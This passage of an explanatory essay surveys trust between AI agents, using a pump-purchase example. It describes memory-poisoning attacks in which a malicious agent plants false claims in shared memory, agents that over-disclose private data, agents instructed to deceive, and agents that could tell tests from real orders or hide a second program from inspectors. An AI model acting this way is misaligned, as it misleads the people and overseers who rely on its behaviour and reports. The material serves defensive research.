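Harmful content had less effect when the memory already held many harmless records. When the agent started with about 48 earlier conversations, the harmful content affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of sequences. These experiments follow one agent's memory over time, so they also don't test transfers between agents.

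### When a claim becomes team experience

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests a memory store that several agents share. Three agents discuss each multiple-choice question for two rounds and answer by majority vote. If the answer is correct, the software saves the whole discussion and can show it to the team later as an example of past success.

A malicious agent on the team helps it answer earlier questions correctly but adds a false claim that bears on a future question. The claim then enters the store because the team succeeded. The table shows how often the team, using GPT-5.4 nano as the model, later switched from a right answer to the one the attacker wanted.

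| Questions | Attacker states the claim directly | Claim in memory, attacker absent | Claim in memory, attacker draws attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reasoning | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Medicine | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |

The claim was far more persuasive as part of the team's history than as one agent's opinion. In one medical case, an honest agent recognised the evidence for the right answer but followed the stored guidance. The agents resisted better on academic questions, where they could work out the answer for themselves.

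With G-Memory, a system that selects and organises past discussions, the full attack succeeded in 22% to 40% of cases. On common misconceptions, the stored claim alone did worse under G-Memory than the attacker's direct statement (13.9% against 25.3%), so memory doesn't always make a claim more persuasive. An auditing agent that reviewed the discussions afterwards also helped, but the attack still succeeded on 67% of medical questions with the simpler memory.

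The attacker had the unusual advantage of knowing the future questions, and each condition ran only once. But the software also made a mistake that can happen without an attacker, which was to treat a correct final answer as evidence for everything the agents had said before reaching it. In the pump order, an on-time delivery would not confirm an agent's passing remark that the supplier never needs checking.

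### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The buyer might try to catch a false entry by asking all five of its agents. Suppose the question is whether the supplier can deliver on Friday, and each agent is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942.

If all five agents repeat one stored entry that has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. Partial copying also reduces the benefit of a majority vote.

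| Agents that repeat the entry | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three or more | 80% |

The difference is larger when the agents are unanimous. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, five independent agents that agree are right 99.9% of the time, while five that repeat the same entry are still right only 80% of the time. If an attacker wrote a false entry and three of the five agents repeat it, the majority is wrong however careful the other two are.

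The buyer can have some agents check the supplier's stock without reading the shared store, then count separate sources instead of agents. This repeats work the store was meant to save. It also may not make the errors fully independent, because agents that run on the same model can misread the same document in the same way.

### Keeping an entry's origin attached

The buyer can count sources only if every entry records its provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and which documents or earlier entries it came from. If the website's figure turns out to be false, the software can follow these links and withdraw the planning agent's entry too. It can't undo a payment or withdraw a copy that an agent has emailed to someone else.

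*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways information's untrusted origin can become hidden. An agent may put a web page's claim into its own words, so the note appears to be the agent's own. A trusted tool may return text that came from an attacker. Or several untrusted documents may repeat a claim, giving the impression of independent support.

Louck proposes limiting what each entry may influence. Software outside the language model labels information by the channel it came through, such as the user, an approved tool or the open web. Anything derived from untrusted information stays untrusted, even if an agent rewrites it. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the software checks whether an untrusted entry supplied an important detail. If so, it blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the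 user approves that exact action.

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a web page that lists a new bank account for the supplier. It can report the account number but can't pay into the account until, for example, the bank and the buyer's supplier register both confirm it. Finding the same number on ten web pages would not count as confirmation.

Louck tested the rule with eight models. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of attacks that hid the origin in one of the three ways. A filter that judged entries by their content stopped the direct attacks but still let through 68% of those that hid the origin. Louck's rule stopped every attack of both kinds and allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. When the labels are right, the rule forbids the actions that counted as successful attacks, which makes the perfect score less surprising.

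The main drawback is that a person has to approve legitimate actions that lack two trusted confirmations. In another test, removing the confirmation route kept attacks at zero but reduced task success from 96% to 77%. The rule also does not stop untrusted entries from biasing what agents say. The purchasing agent could still tell a manager that 400 pumps are available, though the software would show where the figure came from. Louck's design does not cover memory shared between agents, so the result may not hold there.

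Correct provenance does not make an entry true, because even an approved stock system can be out of date.

### Checks as an entry moves between agents

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) check memory entries throughout their life. Their system calculates an entry's risk score from eight signals. The entry's source and the route it has taken make up 44% of the weight, and the rest includes suspicious wording and how much the system trusts the agent that wrote the entry.

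1. When an agent writes an entry, the system can reject it, quarantine it, add a warning or accept it.
2. When an agent searches the memory, the system removes risky entries and ranks the rest by relevance, trust and past usefulness.
3. When an agent asks to promote a private entry to shared memory, the system applies a stricter limit: it blocks a risk score of 0.34 or more, compared with 0.48 for retrieval.
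4. When another agent wants to reuse a shared entry, the system checks that this agent has permission and that the entry isn't in quarantine.

In the main tests, attackers controlled three of eight agents. On questions about long conversation histories, the group completed 73.6% of tasks with all four checks and 60.0% without the promotion check. Removing that check did more harm than removing any other, which makes sense because promotion makes one agent's mistake available to everyone. Without it, the share of final outputs in which an honest agent had retrieved a poisoned entry and failed the task rose from 0.9% to 14.5%.

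In a separate test on choosing software actions, the full MAPLE-Guard system completed 88.4% of tasks, while filtering at retrieval alone completed 65.0%. But with the Gemma 4 model on a test of harmful tool use, 56.1% of honest agents' outputs failed after the agent retrieved a poisoned entry under MAPLE-Guard, compared with 32.3% under PIGuard, which filters retrieved text. In groups of 30 and 50 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced this kind of failure by only about three percentage points.

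In the conditions tested without an attack, the system changed task success by between −1.5 and +7 points, and its checks required no extra calls to a language model. Its need for feedback is a greater obstacle. After each task in the experiments, the system received feedback on whether the agents had answered correctly and used it to raise or lower the trust assigned to the entries they had used. Without that feedback, success on the software test fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. A buyer often can't provide such feedback until the delivery arrives or fails to arrive. The system also relies on accurate records of each entry's source, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged records could get past it.

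### What trust does to private information

Besides accepting false information, agents can share true information too freely. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, October 2025) reports experiments with pairs of agents, one holding sensitive information and the other asking for help. For example, a project manager's agent needs the total payroll for a budget. The personnel agent could give just the total, or add names, salaries and home addresses.

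Xu and colleagues ran 1,488 such exchanges across 19 scenarios and set the information holder's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. For one of the three software frameworks they tested, the table shows how often the holder's reply contained more than the task required.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
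| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Exposure rose with trust for every model, partly because the trust setting itself determined how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it gave. The results therefore show what happens when designers relax those limits as trust rises, but not that agents disclose more after learning from experience that a partner is reliable.

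Xu and colleagues also report that greater trust helped the agents complete their tasks, but that evidence is doubtful. The success rates they give for Llama-3-8B match its exposure rates exactly, and they cite the same chart for both. The benefit is plausible, since an agent that refuses every request is little use to other agents, but the paper doesn't give a clear separate measure of it.

Two defences reduced the exposure of sensitive information at high trust, but both add messages and delay. The first divided the information among several agents so that no single agent could disclose all of it. This reduced Llama-3-8B's exposure from 71% to 38% at high trust, but raised it from 5% to 15% at low trust because the agents had to exchange more messages. The second added a supervising agent, which reduced exposure at high trust to 36%.

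None of these exchanges used shared memory, which could make a disclosure much worse. If the personnel agent's reply is saved there, agents that never asked for the salaries can retrieve them months later. Limiting what each agent writes may not be enough, because entries that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose one entry lists the supplier's lowest price as $30 below its standard quote, and another lists the standard quote as $230. Anyone who reads both can work out that the lowest price is $200.

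Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a related problem in which agents work in a line and each passes its output to the next. If each of N agents' outputs reveals at most ε bits about that agent's own secret, they calculate that the final output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits about all the secrets. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the maximum is 3.1 bits. If the agents' other inputs are unrelated to one another and to the secrets, a simpler argument lowers this maximum to 0.5 bits, the sum of the individual limits, because no agent can pass on more about earlier secrets than it received. In practice, however, agents often have related inputs, as with the two price entries.

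A shared store therefore needs rules about who may read an entry as well as what the entry may influence. When an agent combines several entries, the result should be trusted no more than the least trusted entry, and only agents allowed to read the most private entry should be able to read it. The buyer's finance agent could then read a summary that includes salaries, but the purchasing agent could not. If applied strictly, this rule would soon prevent most agents from reading most summaries, so someone has to approve exceptions, such as releasing the payroll total without the names.

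## Whether one agent can verify another

The buyer can set rules for its own memory store, but not for the supplier's records and software. To avoid having to take the supplier's word, it could ask the supplier to open its logs, show the program that decides whether to keep the deal, or let an inspector examine its agent's model.

### Opening the logs

Sellers who can prove how good they are may do so even if nobody requires them to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for this in 1981. Their arguments concern verifiable disclosure, in which a seller can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

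Suppose five suppliers' agents each have a log of their last 100 orders, and they delivered 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 of those orders on time. The buyer knows the five scores but not which agent has which, and it pays each agent a bonus in dollars equal to the score it expects that agent to have. If every log stays closed, the buyer pays each agent the average, $70. The agent with 90 can therefore gain $20 by opening its log. The remaining agents then average only 65, so the agent with 80 has a reason to open its log too.

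| Scores of the silent agents | Bonus for silence | Gain to the best of them from opening its log |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | $70 | $20 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80 | $65 | $15 |
| 50, 60, 70 | $60 | $10 |
| 50, 60 | $55 | $5 |
| 50 | $50 | none |

The buyer comes to treat silence as a sign of the worst record, so it learns every score. When the supplier could make only claims the buyer couldn't verify (cheap talk), its bias limited it to three different reports.

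AI agents seem well suited to this kind of disclosure, since software can easily copy a complete log. But the argument works only if the buyer knows that a log exists. An agent may have no log because it is new, or because a privacy rule made its owner delete old records. Suppose one agent in five has no log, whatever its true score, and the buyer can't tell which. Agents with scores of 50 and 60 then do best by staying silent and passing for agents without logs. The buyer pays silent agents about $61, so an agent with a score of 60 would lose a little by proving it.

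An agent may also show only part of its log. The agent with 50 on-time deliveries could show just those 50, which look like a perfect record. A buyer who knows there were 100 orders can count the missing ones as failures, so the original argument still holds. Otherwise, the buyer needs a way to notice gaps, such as numbered entries, and assurance that the agent doesn't keep a second log for orders it wants to hide.

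If the agent can fabricate entries, its log is no more reliable than its unverified claims. Customers could sign for each delivery, though a dishonest supplier might invent customers to sign. Receipts from an independent delivery company would be harder to fake. Even a complete and genuine log covers only what the agent has already done.

### Programs that read each other

The program that will handle the next order is more direct evidence of what the supplier will do. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing its own.

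Suppose both firms submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, break it." With the payoffs from before, each firm gets 3. A firm that submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other firm's program breaks the deal. Both firms have reason to keep the deal, even if they will never trade again and no court could fine them. But two programs that always break the deal are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

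Tennenholtz's solution is also brittle. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), an irrelevant change such as an added comment makes the two programs defect against each other. For their programs to cooperate, the buyer's programmers and the supplier's would have to write exactly the same text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

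One proposed program, called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The proof system can establish this from their code, so it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. This works even if the FairBots are written in different languages, and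 also with a limit on proof length, if that limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If the supplier used PrudentBot, a buyer that kept every deal unconditionally would lose its pumps.

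What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired a program that defects unless it can prove its partner will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it can prove its partner will defect. They proved that the first program defects and the second cooperates, however long the proofs they may search. The second program cooperates because it can't find a proof of its partner's defection within its limit. An agent that trusts others until it finds evidence against them can lose in the same way.

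If the other agent's program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). A program could instead run the other one and copy its action, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise running the other program and copying its action.

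With ε at 0.1, two such programs go through about ten runs on average before one cooperates outright. Each earlier run copies the result, so both firms keep the deal. Against this program, a program that always breaks the deal earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and no program can earn more than 3. The method also works with other designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that Oesterheld's program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The method is harder to use in larger groups. With three players, each run may have to simulate two others. When ε is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit.

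### Language models as readers

Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without running it or proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0% when comments and class names were removed, and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled. The models were therefore relying mostly on the code's logic rather than on names and comments. They did worse on programs that make random choices.

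If the errors were random, an error rate of 12% would be low enough to support cooperation in the pump order. Suppose the buyer keeps the deal only when it judges the supplier's program to be cooperative, and is wrong 12% of the time in either direction. A supplier that keeps the deal earns 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average, while one that breaks it earns 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. Keeping the deal earns more until the error rate reaches about 29%. But the errors wouldn't be random, because a dishonest supplier could test many versions of its program on the same model and submit one that the model wrongly judges cooperative.

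Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play this game, with the pump order's payoffs. After every ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's latest program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to deceive where it helped, and others to earn as much as they could without deception. The deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation but took only a moderate amount from the cooperative ones. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that, as the agents began to respond to how earlier rounds had gone.

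Agents could exchange descriptions of their strategies instead of code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player reads the other's strategy in plain English, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies to one another and to themselves, making 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Opus in 79 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. The best strategy, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

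Reading another agent's strategy was much less useful before language models. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models cope better with unfamiliar wording, but they add tendencies of their own. For example, when two players each share only if the other would, the rule allows both to share or both to take. The model chose sharing, though the strategies didn't require it.

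### How much an agent has to reveal

Real agents would usually learn only part of what another agent's program does. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma. They set a transparency level, from 0 (a program learns nothing about its opponent) to 1 (it learns exactly which program it faces). Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with its opponent under full information.

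When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if they compared the text of programs instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The thresholds depend on the programs tested, but partial transparency can be enough.

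However, each player must be able to see the part of the other's program that determines whether it defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could swap its program for one that defects without changing anything the other side can observe, the pure equilibria would have the same outcomes as if the players had seen nothing. The buyer could run the supplier's agent on 1,000 invented orders and see it keep every deal, but the agent could still break a real deal if it can tell tests from real orders. More tests would not solve the problem unless the agent mistook them for real orders.

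### Committing to a simple program

Program equilibrium also assumes that the program a player shows is the one that acts. In Glass's tournament, each player consists only of its text, so it can't describe one strategy and follow another. But a supplier could show the buyer a cooperative program and then use a different one to take the order.

The firms could prevent this by having a platform run a short program that both have read. The supplier pays in a deposit worth more than 2, its gain from breaking the deal. If the delivery company signs a receipt for 400 pumps by Friday, the program returns the deposit. Otherwise the buyer gets it. This is a commitment device, which binds the supplier in a way the buyer can check without understanding the supplier's agent.

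*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 essay by Anni Leskelä, argues that such a device, if simple enough to verify, usually can't represent a complicated contract and may react badly to events its designers didn't foresee. Leskelä's example is automatic nuclear retaliation, where unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches. In the pump order, the program would take the supplier's deposit even if a flood had closed the road. Adding exceptions makes the program fairer but harder to check, and it gives the supplier more ways to avoid paying.

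### What inspecting a mind would require

A deposit covers one promise. If the buyer could verify that the supplier's agent was honest, it would not need a separate device for each new deal. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as something AIs will probably be able to do. An inspector would need at least four things:

- Access to the weights: it needs the model's actual numbers, not a description of the model or a similar copy.
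- Proof of what is running: the agent that takes the order must be using those weights, with known instructions and tools.
- A reliable interpretation: the inspector must be able to tell from the weights how the agent will act, even if someone designed them to mislead it.
- Assurance against later change: the agent must still be the same when it has to keep its promise.

Access to the weights is technically the easiest to provide, since the supplier can send a file. If the supplier doesn't want to give the buyer its model, it can instead give access to an auditor that both firms accept, who examines the weights and publishes a hash of them. The buyer then needs evidence that the supplier's machine is using weights with that hash.

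### What attestation supplies

Attestation is cryptographic evidence, usually from hardware, of which program is running on a machine. A typical check works as follows:

1. The buyer's agent sends the supplier's machine a random number.
2. A protected part of the machine's hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded, including the model's weights.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
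4. The buyer's agent checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with the one the auditor published.

The random number shows that the report is new, so the supplier can't reuse one from last month. The buyer also has to know that the messages it receives come from the machine it checked. The software can create a signing key inside the protected hardware and include the public half in the report. The buyer then accepts only messages signed with that key.

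Attestation therefore shows that the machine taking the order is running the model the auditor inspected, but it does not reveal anything the auditor missed. If the weights contain a hidden tendency to overstate stock, the report will still correctly show that this model is running. Attestation also covers only what the hardware measures, so a report on the weights alone would look the same if the supplier had told the agent to lie.

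The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has broken into the hardware or stolen its key. Attestation also does not cover the supplier's other machines. An honest, fully attested agent could promise the pumps to the buyer while a second system sold them to someone else.

Cryptographers can also prove, without special hardware, that an output came from particular weights and inputs. Producing the proof for a large model takes far more computation than running the model, and the proof would be no better than the hardware method for judging whether the model is honest.

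### Why minds may stay opaque

Verifying another agent also requires interpreting it, which cryptography can't do. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of the essay, Leskelä points out that early arguments for mutual inspection assumed AIs would have clear, compact designs. Systems trained on large amounts of data may be as hard to interpret as brains. AIs trained separately by different methods might understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to cooperate and judge one another.

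Greater intelligence may not be enough for one agent to predict another by inspecting it. Leskelä observes that nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers mostly don't understand even a nematode worm with 302 neurons. A reader objected that researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, whereas someone with a neural network's weights has both and can run the network. The objection is fair, and having the weights makes prediction easier than the comparison with the worm suggests. But running a network only shows what it does in the cases the inspector tries, so the problem of telling tests from real orders remains.

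Another reader proposed such tests, in which two AIs simulate each other in invented situations that would reward betrayal. A third thought that examining a network might be easier than hiding intentions in it. There is little evidence either way for whole agents. An attacker who knew the model's weights got past Brito and Baquero's filter for corrupted caches, and inspectors would have the same problem with a supplier that had trained its model to pass inspection.

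Leskelä takes seriously the idea that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read. They would have an incentive to do so, because agents that others could trust would gain more from trade. So even if early systems were bad at making credible commitments, their successors might be good at it. But before making itself transparent, an agent could secretly arrange something in the outside world, such as leaving a second program with orders to sell the pumps. An inspector could then read every weight in the redesigned agent and find nothing wrong, because the arrangement would be outside it.

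One of Leskelä's readers suggested that an agent could commit through a blockchain to using a particular model. A public log can record the model's hash, but it can't stop the supplier from switching to another model later. To guard against this, the warehouse's system would have to refuse any instruction about the pumps that didn't come with a current attestation for the recorded model. This would also block routine updates until an auditor approved the new version.

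If agents can't read each other, a more capable system might do it for them. Leskelä considers an arbitrator that several agents build together and that verifies commitments but doesn't punish anyone. It would have to remain much more capable than all the agents it examined, which could take more resources than the deals it made possible were worth. A network of partial trust would need fewer resources. For example, agent A understands B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, so A deals with C through B. Trust weakens along such a chain. If each judgment is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. Leskelä calls the step from this idea to practical cases shaky.

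The supplier could also train a simpler agent for this one negotiation while the buyer watches, and send that agent instead. The buyer would then have less to understand. But Leskelä expects that carrying out the agreement will involve the more capable agent, whose intentions remain hidden.

For now, the supplier's overall honesty is much harder to verify than a particular fact or promise. The buyer could ask for attestation of a program that reads the supplier's inventory table and reports only whether the table lists 400 unreserved pumps. Such a program is small enough for an auditor to understand completely. The table could still be false, but the buyer would know that the supplier's agent hadn't changed the answer.

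### The costs of openness

A program that returns only yes or no also protects the supplier's secrets. A full memory log, like a full cache, could reveal the supplier's lowest price and other customers' orders. Agents may disclose nothing to avoid these losses. In the example with five agents, if opening a log cost an agent more than $25, even the agent with the best record would keep its log closed, and the buyer would learn nothing from its silence. Refusing to open a memory log is therefore weaker evidence of a bad record when the log contains other people's information.

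Openness can also make an agent easier to exploit. In Duclaux and colleagues' set of eight programs, three exploited the one that always cooperated, but none could exploit the one that required a proof of cooperation. Publishing a rule is fairly safe if someone who has read it still can't exploit it, but few rules in a language model are precise enough for that. Anyone with the model's weights can search privately for wording that makes it accept a bad price or reveal a secret, then use that wording in a real negotiation.

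Another drawback of verification is that it makes threats more effective as well as promises. Suppose a supplier demands an extra $30,000 for pumps and threatens to withhold them. Withholding them would cost the buyer $50,000 in stopped production and the supplier $5,000. If the supplier can't bind itself to the threat, the buyer can refuse, because the supplier would lose money by carrying it out. If the supplier can prove that its software will automatically withhold the pumps unless it is paid, the buyer does better to pay. Leskelä thinks such commitments could destroy a great deal of value whatever goals the agents have.

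The buyer can try to avoid the trap by committing first, and visibly, never to pay such demands. It can also decline to check whether a threat is real. Verifying another agent usually takes effort from both sides, and Leskelä argues that this favours promises over threats, since the target of a threat has little reason to help prove it is real. The exception is a threat backed by a device so simple that the target can't help understanding it.
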